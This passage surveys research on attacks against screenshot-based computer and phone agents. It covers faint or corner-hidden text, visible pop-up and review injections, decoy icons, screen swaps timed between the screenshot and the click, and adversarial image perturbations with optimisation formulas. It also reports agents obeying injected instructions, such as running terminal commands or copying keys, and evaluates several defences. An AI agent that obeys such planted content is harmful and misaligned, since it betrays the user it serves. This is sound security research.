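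At opacity α, the phone mixes the text's colour with whatever lies behind it:

displayed colour = (1 − α) × background + α × text

The researchers displayed a harmless sentence at five opacities and gave each of six vision models 20 trials at each opacity. On a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), black text at 2% opacity on a white page has a brightness of about 250 (0.98 × 255), compared with 255 for the page. At 2%, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GLM-4V read the sentence in all 20 trials, Qwen3-VL-Plus in 19 and AutoGLM-Phone in 18. Raising the opacity hardly changed the results, because they were already close to perfect.

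This test shows that a model can read the text, but not how often an agent would obey it during a task such as buying a kettle. The researchers also didn't test whether people could see the text, but they cite earlier work that puts the limit of human detection at about 5% opacity under normal viewing.

Phones also have places where text can be fully opaque and still invisible. A phone's screen has rounded corners and often a hole for the camera, but its screenshots are complete rectangles that include the missing areas. For a corner of radius R, the hidden strip at a distance y from the top edge has the width

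w = R − √(R² − (R − y)²)

On a Google Pixel 4, R is 132 pixels, so the strip is about 77 pixels wide at y = 12 and 37 at y = 40. That leaves room for a few small words. The models in all five frameworks read a short command placed there, although the researchers again counted recognizing the text as success.

In a demonstration on the AppAgent framework, the agent read faint text saying that the network was synchronising and that it should wait three seconds before the next screenshot, and it waited. During the delay, the attacking app altered a screenshot, which led the agent to type a string of text. AppAgent's program inserted that string into a command on the PC without checking it, so the PC executed part of the string. In separate tests, text read from the phone's screen started a program on the PC in 20 of 20 trials on four of the five frameworks. Open-AutoGLM resisted the attack because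 it encodes the text before sending it.

These attacks require a malicious app on the phone and an agent that controls the phone through Android's debugging connection. They therefore apply to people who install agent frameworks themselves. The researchers did not test assistants built into phones. On 17 July 2026, The Hacker News found that the vulnerable code was still in the projects' main versions.

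### Instructions in plain view

An attacker doesn't need to hide instructions if nobody is watching the agent. Chaikin and Sahib found that Fellou, another AI browser, somewhat resisted hidden instructions but treated visible page text as trusted. Fellou sent a page's text to its model even when the user only asked it to open the page, and instructions in that text could override the user's request.

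*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested visible instructions on a larger scale. It follows the agent until the agent completes the attacker's task or fails to, whereas an earlier study of adversarial pop-ups counted only whether agents clicked. Its 306 cases use working imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, a messaging service and an email client. The instruction appears in a pop-up on the first three and arrives as a message or an email on the other two. The user has given the agent an ordinary task and left it alone, and the attacker might want it to delete a file, upload private documents or write to someone.

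The researchers ran two kinds of agent. Anthropic's computer-use tool worked from screenshots and had access to the whole computer, while Browser Use worked only on the web. Three language models classified the record of each run by whether the agent had attempted the malicious task and whether it had completed it. Their majority verdicts matched human labels 98% of the time for attempts and 95% for completion. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of cases attempted, then the percentage completed.

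| Site | Claude Sonnet 3.5, computer use | Claude Sonnet 3.7, computer use | Claude Sonnet 3.7, Browser Use | GPT-5, Browser Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 5.6 / 4.4 | 47.8 / 31.7 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 96.5 |
| Booking.com | 17.8 / 12.2 | 59.4 / 36.7 | 100 / 98.3 | 100 / 84.2 |
| BBC News | 1.1 / 0 | 19.4 / 16.7 | 100 / 96.5 | 100 / 96.5 |
| Messaging | 53.9 / 51.3 | 59.0 / 46.2 | 23.3 / 16.7 | 80.0 / 76.7 |
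| Email | 46.2 / 44.9 | 38.5 / 37.2 | 41.7 / 36.7 | 56.7 / 50.0 |

The Sonnet 3.7 columns are not good evidence that screenshots are safer than richer input. The two agents faced different cases, about 219 for computer use and 87 for Browser Use, and Anthropic's tool had its own defences against prompt injection. On the messaging site, computer use was the less safe of the two. The instructions were also in the page's HTML, so Browser Use could pass them to the model as text. DeepSeek-V3, which can't read images, attempted every malicious task on Amazon, Booking.com and BBC News. For these agents, VPI-Bench tests attacks that use visible text, which reaches the model through whichever input the software provides.

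The gap between the two numbers in a cell is the share of cases in which the agent attempted the attack but did not complete it. With Browser Use, GPT-4o attempted 94.7% of the BBC cases but completed only 49.1%. An incomplete attack can still do damage, for example when the agent uploads a file and then fails to delete it.

The user's task made a large difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the malicious task in 96.7% of cases when asked to reply to emails, and in 16.7% when asked to summarise them. An instruction to send something is more plausible when the agent is already sending emails. This may also explain why Sonnet 3.5 identified the attack in about two-thirds of the cases on Booking.com and BBC News, while both Claude models did so in under 16% of the email cases. Placing the malicious message later in the inbox made Sonnet 3.7 less vulnerable but Sonnet 3.5 more vulnerable. A warning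 in the agent's instructions lowered the rates for some combinations of model and site and raised them for others.

These models are all old now, so the results are weak evidence of how often a current model would obey such instructions. The influence of the user's task is more likely to have lasted, because an agent told to answer an inbox can't dismiss every request in it.

### Ordinary-looking reviews and comments

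*MIRAGE* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) limits the attacker to writing reviews, comments, messages or profiles, as any user of a phone app can. In one example, the user wants to find reviews that mention battery life, and a single malicious review leads the agent to put the product in the basket.

The researchers began with 96 real screenshots from ten apps. Their software located the areas that users control, and a language model wrote a payload for each area, rejecting drafts that read like explicit commands. An image generator then redrew the area with the new text in the app's own style. This produced 1,111 screenshots, each aimed at one of eleven outcomes, such as opening a link or granting a permission. Each of five models received a screenshot and a user's goal and chose one action. The attack succeeded if the model chose the action the attacker wanted.

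Success rates ranged from 23.0% for the largest Qwen3-VL model to 30.2% for GPT-4o mini. They varied more by app, averaging 43% on Amazon, 35% on X, 21% on WhatsApp and 20% on TikTok across the models. Guo and colleagues attribute the differences between apps to the share of the screen that user-written text takes up in each one.

Success depended most on what the attacker wanted the agent to do. Attempts to make the agent wait, swipe, give an answer or follow a link succeeded up to 88% of the time. Attempts to redirect it to another control, end its task or make it grant a permission succeeded 17% to 26% of the time, and attempts to make it go back, hold down a control or type text succeeded less often. The overall average therefore mixes nuisances, such as a pointless pause, with more serious results.

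It may also be too high. The researchers didn't measure how the models behaved on the unaltered screenshots, and some models might have swiped or waited anyway. Each test also ended after one action, so a model had no chance to notice its mistake and go back.

A payload that looks fake to people can apparently work on an agent as well as a realistic one. Three people rated the MIRAGE screenshots as more realistic than those of an earlier attack, AgentHazard (3.02 versus 2.52 on a five-point scale), though the raters often disagreed. AgentHazard still succeeded 5 to 21 percentage points more often on the three apps that both attacks covered. Within MIRAGE, realism as scored by a language model had almost no correlation with success (−0.03).

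An attacker with an app on the phone can imitate a whole screen. In the Android framework study, a malicious app waited for WeChat to open and then covered it with a copy of its login page. The user had told the agent to log in, and all five frameworks tried to enter the user's details on the fake page in all 20 trials. The study did not compare the agents with people, who also fall for fake login pages.

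### Decoys that contain no instruction

A screen element can mislead an agent without giving it instructions. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?*, add harmless icons to a screenshot to make the model click in the wrong place. The attack disrupts grounding while the model still tries to do what the user asked, so there are no malicious instructions for a filter to detect.

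One model receives the screenshot, the user's instruction and the correct target, and suggests an icon that might cause confusion and where to put it. Software finds an icon similar to the suggested one in a large collection taken from real interfaces and pastes it into the screenshot. It rejects icons that cover too much of the target or look too much like it. If the tested model still clicks correctly, the software keeps the most promising version and adds more icons, for up to five rounds of three attempts each.

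The researchers used 885 screenshots and excluded any that the tested model already got wrong without added icons, so their results have the baseline that MIRAGE lacks. For comparison, they also placed random icons in random positions. The table gives results for three of the 19 models. The chosen icons in the first two columns came from a search against UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model trained to operate interfaces.

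| Model | Missed the target, chosen icons (%) | Clicked an added icon (%) | Missed the target, random icons (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-7B | 51.7 | 23.3 | 23.4 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 33.0 | 23.7 | 7.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.2 | 15.3 | 3.2 |

The middle column matters more for security. A model that misses the target may click on empty space, which does little harm, but a click on an added icon gives the attacker control over what happens next. With random icons, the models missed more often than usual but almost never clicked the icons themselves, whereas they did click the chosen icons.

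The icons also worked on models other than those used to choose them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed in 22.2% of cases with icons chosen against UI-TARS and in 21.9% with icons chosen against GUI-Owl. An attacker could therefore prepare decoys on a free model and use them against a commercial one.

However, these rates count a case as a success if any of up to 15 attempts worked. After the first round of three attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had missed in only 7.0% of cases. The attacker must also know the screen, the user's instruction and the correct target in advance, and be able to place icons at the positions the search finds. The kettle shop's owner could do this for a predictable step such as checkout, but a customer writing a review could not.

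### When the screen changes before the click

An accurate click can still go wrong if the screen changes before the agent makes it. Jones, Severi and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* that an agent's actions are only weakly bound to what it sees. The agent plans from a screenshot, and nothing confirms that the control it clicks is the one in the screenshot or does what its label suggests. Security researchers call the timing part of this problem "time of check to time of use".

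Jones and colleagues give an example involving Operator, OpenAI's web agent. The user asked it to enter a blog and summarise the latest post. The page had one visible button, for entering the blog, lined up exactly with a hidden form on another site that triggered a simulated payment. Operator clicked the button and submitted the form as the logged-in user. OpenAI has since introduced mitigations. Jones and colleagues describe this as a timing problem, but their page would have deceived the agent even if nothing had changed after the screenshot, so it is a better example of a mismatch between a control's appearance and its effect than of delay.

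In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) timed Claude Opus 4.6 on ten desktop tasks from OSWorld. The delay between the screenshot and the action ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds and averaged 6.51 seconds, much longer than most web pages take to load an advertisement.

The result depends on how the agent identifies its target. A click by coordinates acts on whatever is at that point when it lands, while an element number stays tied to its control even if the control moves. The table shows what usually happens if the kettle page changes while the agent is deciding to press "Add to basket".

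| Change after the agent looks | Click by coordinates | Click by element number |
|---|---|---|
| An advertisement covers the button | Opens the advertisement | Reaches the button or fails |
| The button moves down the page | Hits whatever has taken its place | Follows the button |
| The page removes the button | Hits whatever is there now | Fails |
| The price rises from £25 to £35 | Adds the kettle at £35 | Adds the kettle at £35 |

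Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten open-source agents on nine specially made pages and five real websites. In five of these 14 cases, the layout changed after the agent had looked, for example because an advertisement pushed an item out of place. Seven agents failed all five, while Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser Use, which all act on elements, passed them all. Reading the page's structure was not enough by itself, since Midscene, one of the seven that failed, also reads it but clicks by coordinates.

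Element numbers gave no protection when the information on the page changed. In one test, agents were to buy a ticket if it cost no more than $600. The price rose from $500 to $700 while they were deciding, and all ten clicked the correct button to buy the ticket, relying on the old price. All ten also failed when a one-time code or a CAPTCHA expired before they could submit it.

If an agent switches to element numbers to avoid the problem of moving targets, it becomes more dependent on the labels in its list. Those labels can be false, as in Zhang, Chen and colleagues' experiments with conflicting text.

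### Deliberate timing

In Jiang and colleagues' tests, the page changed on a fixed schedule. An attacker with a program on the same computer can choose when to change the screen. Xu kept a window hidden until one second after the screenshot, then displayed it over a shop's "Place Order" button. Claude Opus 4.6 clicked the attacker's window in all 45 trials, GPT-4o in 57.8% and Qwen3.6-plus in none. The rates differed only because Xu had placed the window where Claude usually clicks, and the other two models tended to click slightly lower. A notification in the corner of the screen redirected no clicks because it covered nothing the agent was trying to click.

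In another of Xu's tests, a completely transparent layer appeared over the web page during the delay and sent the order to the attacker instead of the shop. The layer did not change how the page looked, and the attack succeeded in all trials with Claude and Qwen and in 91.1% with GPT-4o. All of these trials used variations of one simple checkout page, so they show that the method works but not how often it would work on other pages.

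Phones allow a similar switch between whole apps. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes an attack in which a malicious app shows a harmless screen until the agent has looked at it, then brings a different app to the front. The tap the agent planned for the first app lands on a control in the second.

The Android framework study measured a much shorter delay, between the phone saving a screenshot as a file and the PC starting to collect it. This delay, which is separate from the time between looking and clicking, ranged from 50 to 500 milliseconds and averaged about 210. During it, an app with access to the phone's shared storage can alter the file, so the model receives a false image even though the screen itself has not changed. The attack worked in at least 19 of 20 trials on each of four frameworks. The fifth, MobA, sends the image straight to the PC without saving a file that another app could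 alter.

Software can shorten the longer delay by checking the screen again just before it acts. Jiang and colleagues added a monitor that cancels the action if the page's structure or layout has changed since the agent looked. It reduced the vulnerable period from roughly ten seconds to about 0.13 seconds and stopped every failure in their 14 cases, while a written warning to the model had no measurable effect. The monitor can also cancel actions because of harmless changes, which are frequent on pages with rotating advertisements. Xu's version compares screenshots and lists of open windows. It caught every attack that used a window, but almost none that used the transparent layer, because the two screenshots were identical.

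## Imperceptible image changes and captioning models

An attacker can make small changes to thousands of pixels in a seller's photograph. Unlike faint lettering, which a shopper could read by turning up the contrast, these changes contain no text. The photograph looks the same to a person, perhaps with a little noise, but a particular model may respond to it by clicking a button the attacker chose, or may identify the product as a different one. Agents that use a captioning model are easier targets, because an attacker who manipulates the caption gets words into the agent's text input.

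### Searching for the change

An image file stores each pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. The attacker looks for a set of small adjustments to those numbers. Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, write the problem roughly as follows:

maximise over δ: log p(z | x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is the original image, δ is the set of adjustments, and z is the output the attacker wants, such as a false caption. p(z | x + δ) is the probability that the model produces z when it receives the altered image. ‖δ‖∞ is the size of the largest single adjustment, so the condition prevents any number in the image from changing by more than ε.

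Researchers commonly set ε to 16 levels, so a red value of 200 in the kettle's photograph could become anything from 184 to 216. Each change is small, but an attacker can adjust 270,000 numbers in a photograph 300 pixels square.

The usual search method is projected gradient descent. The attacker's software calculates, for every number in the image, whether raising or lowering it would make z more likely. It moves each number slightly in that direction, pulls back any that have passed the limit, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. Like Johnson and colleagues' search for hidden text, the calculation requires the model's parameters. An attacker who doesn't have them can run the search on a similar model and hope that the altered image also works on the target.

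The output z can also be a pair of coordinates. *MissClick* (2026) alters screenshots so that a grounding model clicks inside a region the attacker chose, on tasks where the model clicked correctly before the change.

### From the page to the screenshot

The attacker alters an image on a page, but the model receives a processed copy. The computer adjusts the colours to suit its monitor, and the agent's software resizes the screenshot. Both steps change the pixel values and can destroy the attacker's alterations. They also block a gradient-based search for alterations that work, because gradients can't pass through the standard software for either step.

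Wang, Bloch and colleagues (2025), in *WebInject*, dealt with both obstacles. They trained a neural network for each type of monitor to imitate its colour conversion, which manufacturers' published colour profiles make it possible to simulate. They also replaced the resizing step with a version that lets gradients through. The search then becomes:

minimise over δ: −Σ log Pr(a* | p, r(M(I + δ)), H)

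I is the page as the browser draws it, M is the monitor's colour conversion and r is the resizing. p is the user's request, H is the agent's earlier actions and a* is the action the attacker wants. The sum covers many requests, histories and monitors so that the same change works in varied conditions. The attacker then adds code that draws the altered pixels on the page, while a visitor's clicks still reach the original buttons.

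The researchers tested screenshot agents built on five open models: UI-TARS, Phi-4, Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3. They usually tried to make the agent click a randomly chosen point. The attack succeeded 96% to 98% of the time on every model, averaged over ten sets of real and synthetic pages. Malicious pop-ups with written instructions succeeded at most 34.5% of the time on Llama 3.2 and 14.7% on the others. When the researchers optimised the change on a screenshot and ignored the colour conversion, the attack never worked.

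These rates are the share of model replies that named exactly the action the attacker wanted. The attacker must also control the page's code, and could more simply use that control to change where a button leads, but altering pixels leaves the page normal for human visitors. Wang and colleagues did not test closed models.

### Patches on part of the screen

Most attackers control only an image. *MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren et al., 2025) tested "malicious image patches" that covered about a seventh of the screen, placed in a desktop background or a social media post. The target was a Windows agent whose screen parser supplied Set-of-Mark labels and matching text, and whose Llama 3.2 model then wrote a short program for the computer to run. To succeed, the patch had to make the model write an entire malicious program, 33 or 52 tokens long, without error.

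The table gives the range of success rates across two malicious programs and both locations. The model could choose its most likely output each time or sample with some randomness.

| Patch optimised for | Tested on | Most likely output (%) | Random sampling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request, one screen | The same request and screen | 100 | 100 |
| One request, one screen | New requests, same screen | 57–100 | 31–66 |
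| One request, one screen | Same request, new screens | 0 | 0 |
| 12 requests, 12 screens | New requests and new screens | 100 | 75–90 |
| 12 requests, 12 screens | The same, with a different parser | 40–98 | 24–71 |

A patch optimised for one screen failed when the icons or neighbouring posts changed. Optimising over many screens solved this but took at least 20,000 steps, compared with at most 3,000 for a single screen. The attack worked even though the agent also received thousands of tokens of text, including a description of the screen.

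The patches' success depended heavily on the model. One patch worked at least 92% of the time on the three Llama models the researchers had optimised it for, but failed on a fourth model from the same family. The researchers placed the patches directly in screenshots, and Wang and colleagues object that this skips the colour conversion.

*MIRAGE* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a study of web agents, gives the attacker even less space. The attacker is a merchant or advertiser who can change one picture of about 300 by 300 pixels, roughly a tenth of the screenshot, on an otherwise trustworthy page. This is a different paper from the phone study of the same name by Guo and colleagues.

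The method uses a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a picture in small steps. The software adds some noise to an ordinary picture, then steers each step as it removes the noise, towards a version that makes the target action more likely. It also adjusts the darkest 30% of the pixels by up to 16 levels, because people notice changes less in dark areas. The generator redraws the picture, so the result can differ from the original by more than 16 levels and still look like a normal advertisement. Each image took about an hour to make.

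On 163 tasks from saved web pages, the attack succeeded against SeeAct 70% to 97% of the time, depending on which of four open models it used. Written instructions in the same space succeeded at most 27% of the time. The rates dropped at other screen resolutions, but the researchers expect that optimising for several resolutions would help.

Against closed models, the altered pictures lost their advantage over written instructions. Pictures optimised on the open model LLaVA succeeded 8.4% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 13.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the better of two simple written instructions succeeded 13.5% and 12.3% of the time, respectively. Altering pixels would therefore make an attack on these two models harder to notice, but not clearly more likely to succeed.

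It is also uncertain whether people would notice the changes. Dai and colleagues showed 30 people pairs of attacked pages and asked which one looked malicious. According to the published table, people picked the MIRAGE page in 22 of 300 comparisons. In 55 of 60 comparisons with a reproduction of WebInject, they picked the WebInject page. But the other page always contained a rival attack, often with obvious text, so the test doesn't show whether people would notice a MIRAGE picture on its own. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their patches can be visible on plain, light backgrounds. The usual limit of 16 levels is thus a convention and doesn't guarantee that people won't see the changes.

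### From the model's reply to the computer

A model can write the attacker's command without the computer running it. *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference by putting patches on live pages and letting agents work on virtual machines. The attacker wanted the agent to open a terminal and run a harmful command, such as one that copies a private key or stops a service. The test combined 15 such goals, two pages, four ordinary tasks and five models, for a total of 600 cases. The table gives the percentage that passed each stage.

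| Model | Reply contained the command | Software accepted the action | Computer changed as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2 | 66.7 | 55.8 |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3 | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8 | 43.3 | 14.2 |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2 | 50.0 | 6.7 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| All | 84.5 | 47.0 | 20.3 |

UI-TARS would look like the most vulnerable model if a test checked only the models' replies, but no attack on it succeeded. It tended to click in the wrong places or repeat actions. The first column apparently comes from tests on stored screenshots, so some of the drop from the first column to the second probably comes from moving to a live page, where cropping and compression disturb the patch.

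Position also mattered in a separate test, where a patch worked in 11 of 12 trials at the position used in training and in none of 96 trials at eight other positions. A banner that pushed the page down slightly could therefore have stopped the patch from working.

Some conditions favoured the attacker. The patches measured 700 by 500 pixels and could change by 32 levels, twice the usual limit. All the ordinary tasks required a terminal, so opening one did not depart from the user's request. Still, the successful cases show that an attack can survive the whole process. In one, the agent copied a file for the attacker and then went back to installing the program the user had asked for.

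### How a captioner turns an image attack into a text attack

Wu and colleagues ran the most detailed study of captioners in 2024, mainly with GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced. They wrote 200 adversarial tasks for a classified-ads site, a forum and a shop. The attacker was an ordinary user who could change either the text of one listing or one image in it. Image changes were limited to 16 levels per pixel value, and the image took up less than 5% of the page's pixels. Some attacks misrepresented the item, for example its colour or price, while others tried to make the agent do something else, such as add the item to the basket. Every task began on a page containing the altered item, so reach was fixed at 1.

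| What the attacker changed | Agent's captions | Captions that carried the attack (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Not needed | – | 40 |
| Image | From an open-weight captioner | 92 | 31 |
| Image | From GPT-4o itself | 38 | 19 |
| Image | None | – | 10 |

In the second row, the attacker had the captioner's parameters and could run the search directly on that model. An open-weight captioner often runs on the user's own computer even when the main model is closed. The attack could make the captioner produce sentences that no normal caption would contain, including commands. GPT-4o then received these sentences as text, as if someone had typed them into the listing. An attacker who could change only pixels and had no access to GPT-4o's parameters therefore did nearly as well as one who could write text.

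To trace this, Wu and colleagues draw the agent as a graph. Each component is a node, and each arrow carries one component's output to the next. The number on an arrow is the share of cases in which that output would lead to the attacker's goal if every later component followed it perfectly. For the agent with the open-weight captioner, the graph is:

altered image → captioner → 0.92 → GPT-4o → 0.31 → action

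About 92% of the attacks got past the captioner, but only 31% succeeded overall, so GPT-4o blocked about two-thirds of those that reached it. The attack succeeded 67% of the time with GPT-4V, an older model. Wu and colleagues' best guess is that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to give untrusted text less weight than the user's instructions.

The last two rows of the table show a different attack, because only OpenAI has GPT-4o's parameters. The researchers used four versions of CLIP, an open model that converts images and sentences into lists of numbers and gives similar numbers to a picture and its caption. They searched for changes to the image that moved its numbers towards those of a false description and away from those of a true one. In a test on GPT-4V, 71% of captions matched the false description when the search used all four versions, compared with 9% to 31% when it used only one.

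Resizing the image before GPT-4V received it made little difference to the CLIP attack, whereas Liu and colleagues' patches failed when moved slightly. This may be because the CLIP attack only has to change what the picture seems to show, while the patches had to produce an exact command.

When GPT-4o described each image separately, 38% of its captions were adversarial. Without captions, the altered image was a small part of a large screenshot, and attacks succeeded only 10% of the time. Wu and colleagues investigated this low rate in a simplified test with images on a blank background. The attack succeeded in 13% of cases when the image was small (128 pixels in a 2,048-pixel screenshot) and accompanied by accurate text describing the original, and in 55% when the image was large (256 pixels in a 512-pixel screenshot) and had no such text. An altered kettle photograph that fills a phone's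 screen may therefore be riskier than the same photograph in a grid of products on a desktop.

### Evaluators and search

Some agents check their own work. In one design, an evaluator reads the record of an attempt and either accepts it or writes a criticism and has the agent try again. In another, the agent proposes several actions and a scoring model picks one. Wu and colleagues added each design to the agent with the open-weight captioner and varied which components received the false caption. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

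| Who received the false caption | With an evaluator | With search |
|---|---|---|
| The main model only | 25 | 26 |
| The main model and the checker | 36 | 38 |
| The checker only | 8 | 8 |

Without either addition, the rate was 31%. An evaluator with a clean caption accepted attempts that accounted for 18 of those 31 percentage points and sent the rest back. Second attempts then added 7 points, bringing the total to 25. When the evaluator also received the false caption, it accepted slightly more bad attempts. It also rejected some good ones and wrote criticisms that pushed the agent towards the attacker's goal, so second attempts added about 15 points.

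Search can fail in a similar way, because proposing several actions makes it more likely that one of them serves the attacker's goal, and a deceived scoring model may then choose it. In the last row, the main model received a clean caption and would have been safe by itself.

The increases from 31% to 36% and 38% amount to 10 and 14 tasks out of 200, so chance could account for part of them. An evaluator needs a source of information that the attacker hasn't altered. If it reads the same caption as the agent, it has no independent evidence that the caption is false.

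### Checking captions against the images

Wu and colleagues also tried to defend the agent that used the open-weight captioner. Telling GPT-4o to trust the images over the text and to ignore malicious instructions did not help, and neither did telling it to stop when it noticed a conflict. Having GPT-4o first paraphrase the untrusted text lowered the attack's success rate only from 31% to 27.5%.

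A more thorough check brought the attack's success rate close to zero. The software gave each image to GPT-4o separately, asked for a new caption, and replaced the existing text if the two disagreed. However, this check needs an extra request for every image, and 70% of the pages had more than ten images.

The check also stops only an attacker who targets the original captioner. An attacker who knows about it can use the CLIP attack, which made GPT-4o produce adversarial captions 38% of the time. Wu and colleagues therefore put the upper limit on attack success at 38%. They didn't run this combined attack, and the real rate would probably be lower, since the agent using GPT-4o's own captions followed the attack in only 19% of cases.

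### Newer models

Altered images still fool newer closed models into giving false descriptions. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) optimised images on three CLIP models without querying the target models. Earlier attacks had matched only CLIP's final layer. Nie and colleagues matched several late layers, some of which resemble other models' internal representations more closely. They counted an attack as successful if the target model described the altered image and the attacker's chosen picture similarly.

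With a limit of 16 levels, the attack succeeded 77.2% of the time on GPT-5.4, 81.6% on Claude 4.6 and 80.9% on Gemini 3.1. Halving the limit to 8 levels lowered the average success rate across six commercial models from 81.4% to 47.7%. More reasoning didn't reliably lower the success rate, which on GPT-5.5 was 64% without reasoning and 70% with high reasoning effort. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all described an altered picture of a panda as a dog in ordinary chat interfaces.

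Some evidence suggests that newer models resist attacks better. In *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), models judged whether a picture matched its caption after an attack had altered both. The attack fooled the two smallest GPT-4.1 models in about 69% of cases, GPT-5 mini in 47% and GPT-5 nano in 33%. But Nie and colleagues' high attack success rates on GPT-5.4 suggest that resistance to one attack may not carry over to a stronger one.

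None of these three studies tested an agent. In Nie and colleagues' main tests, the attacker controlled the whole image and success meant a wrong description. On a shopping page, the attacker might control only one photograph in a large screenshot, and Wu and colleagues' success rate fell to 10% in that setting. The closest result for a newer closed model is Dai and colleagues' 8.4% on GPT-5.4, and their method did not use CLIP. None of these studies put one of Nie and colleagues' stronger images inside an agent's screenshot, so a determined attacker may succeed more than 8.4% of the time.

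An agent that sends each product photograph to a closed model for captioning is much closer to the conditions Nie and colleagues tested. The model receives the altered photograph alone and at full size, and its false caption becomes part of the agent's text input. Wu and colleagues' consistency check creates the same conditions, so it might protect less well against these newer attacks than it did against the attack on the open-weight captioner.

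## Experiments that vary the input channel

Success rates from separate attack studies don't show which input is hardest to attack, because each team chose its own models, payloads and goals. Decoy text in the accessibility tree misled some phone agents on up to 98% of tasks, and altered pixels steered some web agents in up to 98% of replies, but neither group of agents faced the other's attack. A direct comparison has to keep the model, task and payload the same and change only the channel. A few experiments come close, and their results disagree.

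### Changing the agent's inputs or the payload's channel

Suppose an attacker adds a box to an online store's kettle page to claim that the shopper's session has expired and ask for a password. The box appears in both the screenshot and the accessibility tree. Researchers can vary what the agent receives by testing text-only, screenshot and combined-input agents on the same page. Or they can give the agent both inputs every time and vary which input contains the box.

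| What the researchers change | Condition | Screenshot | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's inputs | Text-only agent | Not supplied | Contains the box |
| The agent's inputs | Screenshot agent | Contains the box | Not supplied |
| The agent's inputs | Combined-input agent | Contains the box | Contains the box |
| The payload's channel | Attack through text | Clean | Contains the box |
| The payload's channel | Attack through the image | Contains the box | Clean |
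| The payload's channel | Attack through both | Contains the box | Contains the box |

Changing the agent's inputs helps builders learn whether an agent with a screenshot would be safer than one with a tree, but it also changes how well the agent works. An agent that can't find the password field will never type a password into it, so its low attack success rate is easy to mistake for caution.

Changing which channel carries the payload avoids most of this problem, because the agent always has the same kinds of input. It also helps a defender decide which input to filter first. However, some of the conditions are unusual, since an ordinary box on a web page would appear in both the tree and the screenshot. A box that appears only in the tree corresponds to hidden text, and one that appears only in the screenshot to words inside a picture or on a canvas.

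### Steps, episodes and tasks

Researchers also count attack successes in different units, either per step or per episode. An episode is one complete attempt at a task and usually contains several steps. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts to buy the kettle, takes ten steps each time, and clicks on a malicious pop-up in ten of those 100 steps. The rate per step is 10%, but the rate per episode could be anywhere from 10%, if all ten clicks fell in one attempt, to 100%, if one fell in each.

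*Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, 2024) reports a test in which a screenshot agent clicked on pop-ups in 10.4% of steps and at least once in 44.0% of tasks. If every step had carried the same independent risk, an agent that used all 15 permitted steps would have clicked at least once about 81% of the time. The observed task rate was lower probably because the clicks clustered in certain tasks or because many attempts ended early.

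Repeating each task also raises the share of tasks on which an attack succeeds at least once. An attack with a 24% chance of success in each episode will succeed at least once on about 89% of tasks if researchers run every task eight times.

Studies also differ in what they count as a successful attack, which may be a single click, a password in the agent's output, or stolen data arriving on the attacker's server. A model could therefore show a 90% attack success rate in one study and 30% in another without being any safer in the second. Comparisons between conditions within a study are much more reliable than comparisons between studies.

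### Pop-ups on the screen

Zhang and colleagues compared screenshot agents with Set-of-Mark agents, which received a screenshot with numbered elements and the accessibility tree. They used 50 easy desktop tasks from OSWorld and 72 easy tasks from VisualWebArena, a set of web tasks that involve images. The five models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

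The pop-up had a headline that summarised the user's request, an instruction to click at its own position, and a fake "OK" button. For Set-of-Mark agents, it also had a description in the tree that repeated the headline and the instruction. The attacker therefore had to know the user's request, the pop-up's position and how the agent worked. Clicking the pop-up had no effect and the agent could continue, so a susceptible agent could click again at the next step.

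On OSWorld, both screenshot agents and Set-of-Mark agents clicked on the pop-up in at least 80% of the steps in which it appeared. Averaged over the five models, the rates were 93.0% for screenshot agents and 92.4% for Set-of-Mark agents. On VisualWebArena, where the researchers tested only Set-of-Mark agents, the rates ranged from 62% to 78%.

Both OSWorld averages were above 90%, which left little room for the inputs to make a difference, so weaker versions of the pop-up are more informative. The table gives the percentage of steps in which GPT-4-Turbo clicked on each version in OSWorld.

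| Version of the pop-up | Screenshot agent | Set-of-Mark agent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.3 | 91.8 |
| Fake virus warning as the headline | 90.0 | 58.3 |
| Headline based on a guess at the user's request | 53.9 | 34.4 |
| "ADVERTISEMENT" in place of "OK" | 66.5 | 77.9 |
| Instruction without coordinates | 11.3 | 72.8 |
| Empty description in the tree | – | 68.1 |
| No words at all | 2.4 | 3.7 |

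The result for the blank pop-up shows that the attack depended almost entirely on the pop-up's words. Changing them to a virus warning cut the rate by 33.5 points for the Set-of-Mark agent, which also received the warning as text, but by only 3.3 points for the screenshot agent. On VisualWebArena, the same change cut the rate from 62.1% to 1.1% for a Set-of-Mark agent using GPT-4o.

The advertisement label, which appeared only in the image, lowered the screenshot agent's rate by 26.8 points and the Set-of-Mark agent's by 13.9. The researchers also read 50 written explanations from successful attacks on each kind of agent. Screenshot agents mentioned the fake "OK" button in 52% of their explanations and the headline in 2%. Set-of-Mark agents mentioned the button in 6% and the headline, which was also in the tree, in 62%.

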